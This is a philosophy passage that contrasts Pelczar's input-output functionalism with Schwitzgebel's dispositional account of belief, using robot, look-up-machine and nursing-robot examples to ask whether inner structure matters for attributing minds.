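In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines a robot whose artificial brain turns every input into the same output as your brain would, but through quite different internal steps. He thinks the dominant form of functionalism implies that we should deny, or at least doubt, that the robot has a mind, because its internal steps differ from yours. He defends an "input-output" functionalism, on which the robot believes that voles are mammals if you do. He accepts that this holds even if the robot's brain is only an enormous set of spreadsheets, a version of Block's look-up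 machine. But he does not think we can yet judge whether existing language models have cognitive states like ours.

Schwitzgebel argues that we should ignore inner structure when we decide who has a belief. Suppose your friend Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner structure. If we refused to say that Jordan "believes" this, we would need another word for what the two have in common, and we would use it far more often, since it would help us choose a birthday present for either of them. This is a good reason to have a word for what they share, but we may want a narrower one as well. Two nursing robots might behave alike in every situation they meet while their parts are working, but a hospital engineer would still need to know which of them stores the location of the pills in a file that a power cut could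 erase.
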